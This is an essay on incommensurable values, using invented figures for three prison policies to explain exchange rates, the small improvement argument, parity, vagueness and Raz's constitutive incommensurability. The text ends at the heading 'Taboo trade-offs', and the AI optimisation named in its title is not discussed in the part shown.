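# Incommensurable values and prison reform: why some social problems have no common metric, and what follows for AI optimisation

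## What would it take to measure prison policies on one scale?

People judge prisons by several standards: whether the public is safer, whether offenders get the punishment they deserve, how much liberty the state takes away, how decently it treats prisoners, whether they reoffend after release, and how much prisons cost. A reform that does well by one standard often does badly by another. A common metric would rank policies overall by giving each one a number on a single scale.

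People have long asked whether one scale can measure values as different as liberty and safety. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans, who found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Aristotle later applied the word to values that share no unit. He doubted that money could measure them all, but thought it might do well enough for practical purposes.

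### Three policies, four criteria

An invented jurisdiction has 10,000 prisoners. It can keep its present policy (K), shorten sentences (S), or improve the prisons while leaving sentences unchanged (R). The table gives made-up figures for the yearly effects of S and R compared with K. We assume for now that everyone involved knows and accepts these figures.

| Change from K, per year | S: shorter sentences | R: better prisons |
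|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 1,000 person-years gained | no change |
| Public money | $40m saved | $20m spent |
| Serious offences | 300 more | 200 fewer |
| Prison conditions | no change | better for all 10,000 prisoners |

A person-year of liberty is a year that one person spends outside prison instead of inside, so S amounts to about 1,000 fewer people in prison on an average day.

One policy dominates another when it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. None of S, R and K dominates another. S is better than R by 1,000 person-years and $60m, but worse by 500 serious offences and the improvement in conditions. Even K, which looks like the weakest option, brings fewer offences than S and costs less than R. All three are therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative improves on any of them in one criterion without doing worse in another. The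 test can't narrow down these three, but it can rule out other proposals. If an official proposed to buy the same improvements as R for $30m, R would dominate the proposal, and everyone could reject it without discussing what liberty is worth.

To get further, an evaluator needs exchange rates, each of them the amount of one value that makes up for the loss of a unit of another. Let ℓ be the largest number of extra serious offences she would accept for one person-year of liberty, m the number she would accept for $1m saved, and c the number she would accept for better conditions for all 10,000 prisoners. If she counts everything in offences avoided, K scores zero and the other two score as follows:

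S = 1,000ℓ + 40m − 300

R = 200 + c − 20m

If m is 2 and c is 50, R scores 210. An evaluator who would accept one extra offence for every five person-years of liberty (ℓ = 0.2) gives S a score of −20 and ranks R first, K second and S last. A second evaluator, who agrees on every fact in the table but would accept one extra offence for every two person-years (ℓ = 0.5), gives S a score of 280 and ranks it first, followed by R and then K. Counting in dollars instead of offences would change the scores but not either ranking.

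K never comes first by this method if every criterion has positive weight. Twice the score of S plus three times the score of R is 2,000ℓ + 20m + 3c, which is then positive, so S and R cannot both score below K. Yet a person could sensibly favour K. She might hold that no gain in liberty or money excuses 300 more victims, and also that the state should not spend another dollar on prisons. She would not be trading the values at constant rates. Adding up the effects at fixed rates is therefore already a substantive choice about how the values relate, and here that choice rules out K.

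### What kind of scale?

Scales differ in how much their numbers mean. In the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens's classification, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On a cardinal scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful. Celsius is cardinal in this sense, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Kilograms and seconds have a real zero, so their ratios are also meaningful.

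Person-years, dollars and offences each have a cardinal scale, but prison conditions may have no such scale. An inspector could grade a prison from 1 to 5, but a move from 1 to 2 might not relieve as much misery as a move from 4 to 5. Using the single number c in the sums above already requires more information than such a grade could provide.

Ranking three policies requires less than this. Chang pointed out in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. An evaluator who ranks R first, S second and K third can number them 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 12 and 1. Either set of numbers is a common metric only in the ordinal sense, since it shows the order of the policies but not how far apart they are. Setting exchange rates between liberty, safety, money and prison conditions requires a cardinal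 scale that covers all four.

Even the thin sense rests on an assumption called completeness, which says that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) describes how the usual methods give each option a real number and rank the options by those numbers. Of two real numbers, one is always at least as large as the other, so these methods cannot represent a ranking that includes options that can't be compared. The founders of the theory assumed completeness without proving it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked their readers to accept, for the moment, the picture of a person with a clear preference between any two imagined events, and Leonard Savage made comparability his first axiom. An analyst who computes scores for S and R has already assumed that the two can be ranked, so the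 scores are not evidence that they can be.

### Values that differ, options that compare

The claim "S is better than R" is unfinished until we say in what respect, just as "this stick is greater than that one" is unfinished until we specify length or weight. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration. On cost, S ranks first, K second and R last. On public safety, the order is reversed. On liberty, S ranks first, and K and R tie behind it. Each of these rankings is complete and requires no exchange rate between values. The difficulty arises only when the covering consideration is a penal policy's overall value.

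This makes it easy to spot when someone evades a choice by switching to a different one. Chang imagines someone who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or a Bach concert will give more pleasure, and who decides by novelty instead. The choice is justified, but in a different choice situation. A ministry does the same when it cannot settle whether S or R is better overall and so picks the cheaper one.

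Covering considerations also help to separate a claim about values from a claim about options. The first is that liberty and safety have no fixed rate of exchange. The second is that neither S nor R is better, and they are not equally good. People often infer the second from the first, but it doesn't follow. Suppose a version of S gained the same 1,000 person-years and saved the same $40m, but caused one extra burglary a year. Liberty and safety would be just as different in kind as before, and almost everyone would still rank that policy above K. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, gives a similar example using justice and mercy, which plausibly share no unit. A state policy of proportional punishment still does more for the legitimacy of the state than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

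The economist Amartya Sen (2016) is blunter in *Reason and Justice*, calling non-commensurability "a much over-hyped issue". Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose the banana without a common unit for fruit. He is right that people can choose without such a unit, but this example is easy because one option is clearly better for the person choosing. The choice between S and R is less one-sided, because one policy results in 500 fewer offences a year and the other preserves 1,000 more person-years of liberty. It may still be possible to rank the two policies, but not by the quickest method, which is to convert both differences to a common unit and compare them.

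Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. Chang calls items "incommensurable" when no cardinal unit can measure them together, and "incomparable" when no positive relation holds between them. A positive relation describes how two things compare (better, worse, equally good), not merely how they don't. Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the modern debate, treats the two words as synonyms. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for two things when neither is better and they are not equally good, whereas an earlier edition opened with values that cannot be reduced to a common measure.

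From here on, values are *incommensurable* if no fixed exchange rate holds between them. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. They are *incomparable* if no positive relation holds between them. Incomparability is the stronger claim because it also rules out any relation beyond better, worse and equally good, and some philosophers think there is one.

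### Three obstacles to a verdict

Suppose the jurisdiction's officials study the table for a month and still cannot say whether S or R is better. Three things might be wrong, and each calls for a different remedy.

They may not know the policies' effects. The figure of 300 more offences is invented, and a real ministry would have an estimate with a range around it. The evaluator with ℓ at 0.5 scored S at 280 and R at 210. If the true figure were 450 more offences, her score for S would drop to 130 and she would rank R higher, even though her values hadn't changed. Sen calls this kind of gap tentative because the right information would close it.

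People may also disagree about how much weight each value deserves. The two evaluators above have the same facts and each has a complete ranking, but they rank the policies differently because one cares more about liberty relative to safety. More research on reoffending will not resolve their disagreement. Sen observes that people can agree that economic equity and personal liberty both matter and still give them different weights.

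The remaining possibility is that a single official who has all the facts and has reflected as much as she can still has no ranking of S and R. Sen's example is a man who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. The man may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen calls this kind of incompleteness "assertive" and insists that it can result from completed reasoning, not laziness.

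An observer cannot tell from the ranking alone which obstacle produced its gaps. Both evaluators put R above K but disagree about where S belongs, so a ranking limited to the comparisons they agree on puts R above K and has two gaps, S against R and S against K. A single official who finds every value of ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable, and cannot narrow the range, would reach the same ranking with the same gaps if she asserted only what holds across the whole range. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that completeness is often too demanding for social evaluation where people disagree, for instance over aversion to inequality. Their argument is a good reason to let a public ranking have gaps, but it is not evidence that any member of the public has gaps in his own ranking.

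To find out why officials hesitate between two prison policies, we have to see how they respond when something changes. If they lack facts, telling them the true number of extra offences should end the hesitation. If they disagree with each other, each official should give a firm answer and repeat it next month, but different officials should give different answers. If the policies have no ranking, the hesitation should persist even after officials have learned the facts and reflected on them. Officials might also hesitate because they are indifferent, so the usual check is to make one option slightly better. This should settle the choice if they were indifferent, but may not if there is no ranking. This test is the core of what philosophers call the small improvement argument.

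Economists have looked for missing rankings in the laboratory. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), subjects ranked gambles for money and could leave pairs unranked. About 40% did so at some point, though not often. Subjects with precise beliefs about the odds did it about as much as subjects with vague ones, and the gaps persisted when the odds were objective. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute the gaps mainly to imprecise tastes, as one would expect if subjects lacked a ranking rather than facts. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) points towards beliefs instead. Roughly half its subjects behaved as if they held several probability estimates at once and preferred an option only when every estimate favoured it. Both results can be true, since a person may be unsure of the odds and of her own priorities.

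Indifference is harder to rule out. The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let subjects choose several items from a menu, so anyone who was indifferent had no reason to hide it. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found in *Difficult Decisions* that people who deliberately randomise may be indifferent, hedging, or unable to rank the options, so an official's offer to toss a coin between S and R doesn't show which of these applies.

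Forcing people to answer can also mislead. Nielsen and Rigotti found more inconsistencies and reversals when they made subjects choose. Cailloux and Destercke describe an older study in which people considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When subjects were simply asked to choose, 48% chose the full clean-up. Other subjects saw the same problem with one figure left blank and stated an exchange rate by filling in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their rates implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. Cailloux and Destercke treat such reversals as evidence that preferences can be incomplete, because they define a preference as something that stays the same when only the presentation changes. A sceptic can reply that these people had a complete ranking and that at least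 one of the two questions measured it badly.

Most of these subjects were ranking gambles and small rewards, with nobody's liberty at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to prison policy, though the procedures could. A ministry could ask its officials to choose between S and R, ask them separately how many offences would make the two equal, and let them answer that they cannot say. It could also ask what they would give up to postpone the decision, since being willing to give something up for a delay is one proposed sign that a person has no ranking yet.

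## Can one option be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another?

The Trichotomy Thesis, as Chang calls it, is the natural assumption that two things can compare in only three ways: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. If an official knows every figure in the table and still cannot rank S and R, her case may be a counterexample, or she may have failed to see how the two policies compare. Philosophers have argued about cases like hers for decades, and much of the debate is about one short argument.

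### The small improvement argument

Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better for her, which might mean that they are equally good. Now suppose the legal career paid slightly more, say $1,000 a year. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra pay would make law the better choice. Many people judge that it doesn't, and conclude that the careers were not equally good.

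The idea is older than Raz's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named it the small improvement argument and set out its premises. To apply it to prisons, let S+ be identical to S except that it saves $41m a year instead of $40m. All comparisons are of overall value as a penal policy.

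1. S is neither better nor worse than R.
2. S+ is better than S.
3. S+ is not better than R.
4. Therefore S and R are not equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The conclusion follows by transitivity. Suppose S and R were equally good. S+ is at least as good as S, so it would also be at least as good as R. R could not be at least as good as S+, because then S, as R's equal, would also be at least as good as S+, contradicting premise 2. So S+ would be better than R, which contradicts premise 3. S and R are therefore not equally good.

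Someone who rejected transitivity could avoid this conclusion by calling S and R equal while denying that S+ is better than R. A few philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, think that "better than" is sometimes not transitive. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, find transitivity far more compelling than the alleged counterexamples and point out that the best-known arguments for incomparability depend on it.

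Premise 2 holds because S+ dominates S. The other two premises are open to dispute, and no evaluator with exact exchange rates could accept both. If m is 2 and c is 50, as before, R scores 210. S also scores 210 if ℓ is exactly 0.43, but then the extra $1m raises S+ to 212, which makes it better than R. At any other value of ℓ, S is already better or worse than R. The argument is therefore addressed to people who have looked for a precise rate for liberty and not found one, and it has no force against someone who already has one.

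How could such people know that premises 1 and 3 are true? Some philosophers accept both premises and conclude that S and R are incomparable, or that they are related in some way other than better, worse or equal. Others say that the premises are neither true nor false. A third group says that at least one is false and that nobody can tell which.

### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the two careers are incomparable. On this reading, S and R each do better on some criteria, and there is no further truth about how they compare overall.

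Chang thinks this conclusion goes too far. The argument rules out three relations, so it establishes incomparability only if there are no others. She proposes a fourth, parity. Her main example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Suppose that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. They may still be comparable, and she argues that they are by what she calls the chaining argument:

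- Imagine a sculptor who is slightly worse than Michelangelo in one respect of creativity and just like him in all others. Then imagine one slightly worse than that, and continue until you reach Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.
- Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
- When two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
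- Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and with the next one up, and so on back to Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but none of the usual relations holds between them, some other relation must hold. Chang doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If she did, she wouldn't need the chain, since Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi.

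We can build the same chain for prisons by removing S's liberty gain one person-year at a time, then worsening its finances $1m at a time until it costs $20m a year, as R does. After 1,060 steps, the resulting policy matches R on liberty and cost but has 500 more serious offences and worse prison conditions, so R is plainly better. If no single step can create or destroy comparability, R must also be comparable with S.

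One objection is that R beats the last policy in the chain by dominance, which requires no weighing of liberty against safety. If dominance were the only way to rank penal policies, a small change in a single respect would make two incomparable policies comparable. Just before the last step, the reduced version of S still costs $1m less than R, so neither policy dominates, but after that step R dominates. Chang accepts that her principle fails where comparisons follow a rule of this kind, and restricts it to values that can be balanced against each other. Someone who thinks liberty and safety cannot be balanced will say the argument never applies to S and R.

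Chang's partial answer is that we can almost always compare a token amount of one value with an impressive amount of another. If a version of S gained one person-year of liberty, cost the same as R and led to 500 more serious offences, R wouldn't dominate it, but hardly anyone would hesitate to call R better. So we can weigh liberty against safety in extreme cases. The chain was supposed to establish whether we can still do so when 1,000 person-years are at stake.

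A chain can also break if a change in amount brings in a new kind of value. Chang's example is a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, at which point she is rich. A large enough fall in the prison population might let the state close a prison, which matters to the town around it. Chang replies that she needs only one chain where this doesn't happen, and she thinks the sculptor example provides it.

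A more serious difficulty is that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang suggested that "comparable" is not vague in the way "heap" is, because things can't be more or less comparable, although she wasn't sure that this settled the matter. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her defence fails and that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". If he is right, each of the 1,060 steps could seem to preserve comparability even though the options stop being comparable somewhere along the way.

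The argument for parity also works by elimination, and Chang calls it only half of her case. It supports the existence of a fourth relation without explaining what the relation is.

Derek Parfit and James Griffin had earlier written of "rough equality". In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it doesn't follow that he is better than the Novelist. Parfit concluded that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and not because our concepts are vague or our knowledge is incomplete.

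Two options can be roughly equal in Parfit's sense even if they differ greatly and the choice between them matters. S and R could be roughly equal, for example, even though the choice affects 500 victims of serious offences a year. Chang says Parfit's proposal differs from parity because it keeps the usual three relations and lets each be either precise or rough. Parfit's remarks are brief, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to say exactly how the two ideas differ.

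### Vagueness

A vague word has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald, some are clearly not, and for others it seems neither true nor false that they are bald, even after someone has counted their hairs. Griffin and John Broome think "better than" is vague in the same way, so Griffin's "rough equality" is closer to vagueness than Parfit's is. On this reading, "S is better than R", "R is better than S" and "S and R are equally good" are all neither true nor false. The official faces a borderline case of a familiar relation, and premises 1 and 3 of the small improvement argument are not true. In a later reply to critics, Chang agrees that the small improvement argument is by itself consistent with vagueness.

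This reading has the advantage of economy, since almost everyone already accepts that evaluative words have blurred edges. Broome goes further and argues that these blurred edges leave no room for incommensurability. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which covers every comparative of the form "Fer than", such as "better than" or "taller than":

*Once "y is Fer than x" is false, "x is Fer than y" can no longer be indeterminate. It must be either true or false, so if it isn't false, it is true.*

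In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson reconstructs the argument with a philosophy job and a range of banking jobs that pay between $10,000 and $1m a year. The argument works equally well for prisons. If we vary only how much money S saves, S is clearly better than R when it saves an enormous amount and clearly worse when it costs an enormous amount. Suppose that between these extremes there is a zone of incommensurability, where it is *false* that either policy is better and *false* that they are equally good. This zone surely has no sharp upper edge, because there is no exact dollar at which S stops being incommensurable with R and becomes better.

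Take a version of S at the blurred upper edge and call it S\*. It is either incommensurable with R or better than R, and it is indeterminate which. So it is false that R is better than S\*, but not false that S\* is better than R. By the collapsing principle, it is *true* that S\* is better than R, so S\* is not at a blurred edge after all. The same reasoning applies to any other option at a blurred edge, so a zone of incommensurability could only have sharp edges. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that the whole zone consists of borderline cases.

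Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, which Erik Carlson attacked in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). In one of his counterexamples, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill. Alf is clearly not worse. But it may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill is part of being a good philosopher, and if so, it is indeterminate whether Alf is better. The principle rules out this combination. Broome replied that the example assumes such indeterminacy can exist, which is the point in dispute.

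Elson offers a counterexample that this reply doesn't answer. Suppose one set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A has ten tall men, set B has ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and set C has eleven tall men. It is false that A is settaller than B, and not false that B is settaller than A, so the principle implies that B is settaller than A. That is true only if the eleventh man in B is tall. B is certainly not settaller than C, and it is indeterminate whether C is settaller than B, so the principle also implies that C is settaller than B. That is true only if the same man is not tall. The principle thus turns an ordinary borderline case into a contradiction. Denying that there are borderline cases would give up the vagueness that Broome needs.

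Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker principle to avoid the most common kind of counterexample. Elson himself defends the vagueness reading without any such principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. The reading is therefore defensible even if Broome's argument for it fails.

Chang argues that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. Suppose Jack must sort people into "bald" and "not bald", with nothing at stake, and he comes to Herbert, a borderline case. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if they give different answers on whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they do disagree, and they can argue about it. Chang says that a hard comparison, unlike a borderline case, leaves a question open after we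 have listed all the admissible ways of settling it.

Chang's contrast seems at first sight to fit S and R, since a minister could not settle which policy is better by adopting a new definition of "better". But people also refuse to toss coins over ordinary vague words when much depends on them. For example, no court would toss a coin to decide whether a particular punch counts as a "serious offence" if the answer added years to a sentence. Chang excludes such cases by requiring that the sorting take place outside any practical context. Two prison policies are difficult to consider in that way, so our reluctance to toss a coin over S and R may come from the stakes and is weak evidence against vagueness.

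### A right answer that nobody can see

Donald Regan holds that one of the three usual relations always applies, even when we cannot tell which. Forrester has more recently defended a similar view. It resembles epistemicism, a theory of vagueness on which an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, although nobody can know that number. In the prison case, there would be an exact amount of savings at which S becomes better than R. The officials already know the effects of both policies, so their ignorance would be about how much each effect matters.

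On this view, people who assert premise 1 of the small improvement argument have mistaken their own uncertainty for a fact about the options. One of Chang's several replies concerns taste. If you have tried a coffee and a tea and neither tastes better to you, and a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee, it is hard to see what you could be uncertain about. This is persuasive for drinks, because you are the authority on your own tastes, but nobody has that authority over the value of 1,000 person-years of other people's liberty.

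In another of Chang's examples, which is closer to policy, a hiring committee studies the work of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, gathers opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members believe they have positive evidence that neither is better, and don't feel unsure. Chang says that anyone who thinks they are mistaken must explain why careful people so often make this mistake. The demand is fair, but one possible explanation is that people who have studied a close question for months without finding a winner are inclined to report that there isn't one.

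Chang also gives a form of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose that an extra $1m in savings could never turn a version of S from worse than R to better than R. Then, as savings rise from very low to very high, some version of S must be neither better nor worse than R. If that version were equal to R, saving $500,000 more would make it better than R and saving $500,000 less would make it worse. An extra $1m would then turn a worse version into a better one, which contradicts the supposition, so the version isn't equal to R either.

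Epistemicists will reject this premise, though it is attractive, and so will anyone who thinks the exchange rates are exact. If ℓ is 0.45 and m and c are unchanged, S overtakes R when its savings pass $30m. S scores 209 if it saves $29.5m and 211 if it saves $30.5m, while R scores 210. If there is one correct set of exchange rates, there is a tipping point like this one, however arbitrary it looks.

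Dorr and colleagues defend full comparability with an argument about language. They argue that every comparative obeys a principle they call Comparability: if two things can both be assessed for how F they are, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The requirement that both can be assessed excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song. They regard Comparability, like transitivity, as part of the logic of comparatives. If it is true that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, transitivity lets us conclude that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what the invented word "glof" means.

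One set of their arguments starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which holds that anything good is better than anything that isn't. The principle sounds obvious, and it considerably restricts incommensurability. If S is a good penal policy and R is not, S is better, however different the values on each side. Two incommensurable policies would therefore have to be either both good or both not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments that rely on this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable values.

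The opposing case is that many comparatives combine several dimensions without a rule for weighing them. Dorr and colleagues take an example from the linguist and philosopher Hans Kamp: Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities count towards cleverness, and Kamp saw no procedure that settles which of the two is cleverer. "A better penal policy" has at least as many dimensions, and Comparability, even if true, doesn't supply the missing weights. It is also compatible with the vagueness reading, because Dorr and colleagues accept that "S is better than R or it isn't" can be true when the comparison is vague. One of the three relations can therefore hold without there being a determinate fact about which.

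### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz's model makes incommensurability less mysterious by treating claims about what is better as claims about which preferences are appropriate. One option is better than another if every rational person must prefer it, and two options are equally good if every rational person must be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. The model can be pictured as a set of permissible rankings, each of them complete, with two options being incommensurable when the rankings conflict over them.

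Suppose that reason permits exactly two weightings, those of the two evaluators who first scored S and R.

| Policy | Score at ℓ = 0.2 | Score at ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| S | −20 | 280 |
| S+ | −18 | 282 |
| R | 210 | 210 |
| K | 0 | 0 |

S+ scores higher than S in both columns, so S+ is better than S. R is better than K for the same reason. But R scores higher than S in one column and lower in the other, so R and S are incommensurable. R and S+ are also incommensurable, despite the extra $1m in S+. All three premises of the small improvement argument are therefore true here, even though each weighting ranks every pair of policies.

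The comparison has to be made one column at a time. If we summarised each policy by the range of its scores, S would run from −20 to 280 and S+ from −18 to 282. These ranges overlap almost entirely, and we couldn't tell from them that S+ is better than S at every permissible weighting. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

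The model allows for more than four relations. A person can prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no preference at all. Any combination of one or more of these attitudes might be permissible, which gives 15 possibilities. It is natural to call two options incomparable when the only permissible attitude is to have no preference. Rabinowicz presents the 15 as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some out.

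Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who also model value by permissible preferences, write about degrees of commensurability. The example suggests why degrees might be useful. If every ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 were permissible, R would rank above S for all values below 0.43, which is about three-quarters of the range. S and R would still be incommensurable, but R would be closer to being the better option.

Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's model allows one option to be at least as good as another, but not vice versa, without being better. Suppose the only permissible values of ℓ were 0.43 and 0.5. The two policies tie at 0.43 and S wins at 0.5, so everyone must either prefer S or be indifferent. In the model, this makes S at least as good as R, while R is not at least as good as S. We would normally conclude that S is better, but in the model it isn't, because indifference is also permissible.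 Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also uses the model to cast doubt on Broome's claim that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. It can be vague which rankings are permissible. Suppose every ℓ from 0.2 to 0.5 is clearly permissible and 0.15 is a borderline case. A version of S that saves $130m more than the original scores at least 240 at every clearly permissible ℓ, which is more than R scores. At 0.15 it scores 190, which is less than R. It is therefore indeterminate whether this version is better than R, and false that R is better than it, which the collapsing principle rules out. The original S is still clearly incommensurable with R.

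The model does not determine which weightings are permissible, and deciding this is the hard part for prison policy. Disagreement between two evaluators about ℓ does not by itself make S and R incommensurable, since one of them may be unreasonable. For example, someone who gave no weight to the liberty of prisoners from a despised minority would also have a complete ranking, but it would not be evidence about the value of S and R. To infer incommensurability from disagreement, we have to argue that a well-informed and reasonable person could adopt either weighting.

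### What the official should do

Suppose the official has to choose between S and R next week. If the epistemic reading is correct, she may choose the worse policy and never find out. More reflection could help her, at least if it is possible to know which policy is better, so she would have a reason to delay the decision. Of the readings considered here, only this one allows for a right answer that she doesn't know.

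On the vagueness reading, more reflection would not uncover a determinate answer, because there isn't one. Each way of making the word "better" precise may yield one of the three relations, but no fact determines which way is correct. It may then be indeterminate which policy she is justified in choosing.

If S and R are on a par, she may choose either. She could still misjudge how they compare, for instance by thinking they are on a par when R is better. But if she is right that they are on a par, there is no better policy left for her to find. Parfit's rough equality would have much the same consequence, and in Rabinowicz's model she may choose by any permissible weighting.

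Philosophers disagree most about how the official may choose if the options are incomparable. Chang believes that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options, so on her view the official could only choose arbitrarily. Raz thinks that reasons support each option and that the official may follow either set. Sen's rule of maximisation also permits either choice, because it requires only that she choose an option no worse than any other available. But if she may use this permission repeatedly, she could move from S+ to R and then from R to S, and end with $1m a year less than she started with.

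## Why might liberty, safety and justice have no rate of exchange?

The small improvement argument is about how two options compare. It doesn't explain why an official who knows every fact about S and R would be unable to settle on a value for ℓ, the number of extra serious offences she would accept for one person-year of liberty. Several philosophers argue that something about liberty or justice themselves, or about how people ought to regard such values, rules out a rate of exchange.

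### Many values

The usual starting point is the British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who held that people have many ultimate ends, that these ends conflict, and that no society could bring them all into harmony. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he also warned against hiding the conflict by redefining the words. A state that restricts liberty for the sake of justice may make up for the loss, but people still have less liberty than before. On Berlin's view, a minister who defends a long sentence as a higher form of freedom for the prisoner is concealing the prisoner's loss of liberty.

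Berlin's position is a form of pluralism, the view that there is more than one basic value. Two policies can be easy to rank even when the values at stake differ in kind, as the example of one extra burglary showed. Pluralism also does not entail that liberty and safety have no rate of exchange. The evaluator who set ℓ at 0.5 can think that they have nothing in common and still know exactly how much of one she would give up for the other. Berlin himself allowed that a gain in one value can compensate for a loss in another, which is a comparison, though not at a fixed rate.

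Recognising only one basic value would not guarantee a rate of exchange either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang has pointed out that two pleasures might be incomparable for that reason, though Mill may not count as a monist (someone who recognises only one basic value) if he held this view. Lawmakers who cared only about suffering would still have to compare a burglary victim's fear of her own house with a prisoner's ten years of boredom.

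### Refusing to name a price

Raz's more specific reason is that the lack of a common measure can help make a good what it is, which philosophers call *constitutive incommensurability*. Suppose someone offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this reaction is part of having a companion. Someone who thinks money can measure companionship is incapable of having that kind of relationship, though she is not making a mistake.

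People who refuse money to stop seeing a friend do give up companionship for money when they move to a distant city for a better-paid job, and nobody finds the suggestion of moving insulting. Raz explains the difference by what each exchange symbolises. Work and friends compete legitimately for a place in someone's life, whereas taking cash to stop seeing a friend shows a lack of respect for that person.

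People judge penal policy in a similar way. If a convicted man offered the state $1m to take a year off his sentence, most people would want the state to refuse, whatever else it could do with the money. Yet many of the same people would count the $40m that S saves as a point in its favour. Raz's distinction explains how they can hold both views, since selling a person his release puts a price on justice, while a budget that affects the length of sentences is one consideration among many.

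In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) reconstructs Raz's argument that refusing to sell a friendship requires believing that friendship and money are incomparable. The argument works by elimination. If you thought a friendship was worth less than the money, or the same, your refusal could not express a high regard for it. If you thought it was worth more, you should be happy to buy a friendship at the right price, but people are not. The only remaining possibility is that you believe the two cannot be compared.

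Chang rejects the argument on several grounds. Most friends would surely say that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, and saying so doesn't disqualify them as friends. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable cannot express respect for friendship over money. When people praise a great pianist's performance as "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than the rest, which is a comparison.

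A ranking would also explain the refusals. Someone might put avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. She would then refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, although she ranks friendship above money. Raz concedes that such a ranking fits the behaviour but denies that it captures how people value their friends. Chang thinks Raz and others have mistaken an emphatic kind of comparability for incomparability.

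Her other objection is that Raz makes incommensurability relative to convention. The conventions of friendship require friends to believe that friendship and money are incomparable, so the two are incomparable for people who take part in friendship, and may be comparable for people who don't. Raz recognises no neutral standpoint from which either group is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how damaging this is. It may not matter much for an individual deciding how to live, but it matters more for a prison policy, which applies to people inside and outside any given convention, and which a ministry has to defend to all of them.

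Even if Raz is right, his argument covers only part of the choice between S and R. Chang explains that "money" in this debate means ordinary market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise, and excludes things money can buy that are valuable in a deeper way, such as a life-saving operation. The $60m difference between S and R might pay for such operations. The hardest part of the choice is also between liberty and safety, neither of which is a market good.

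### Taboo trade-offs

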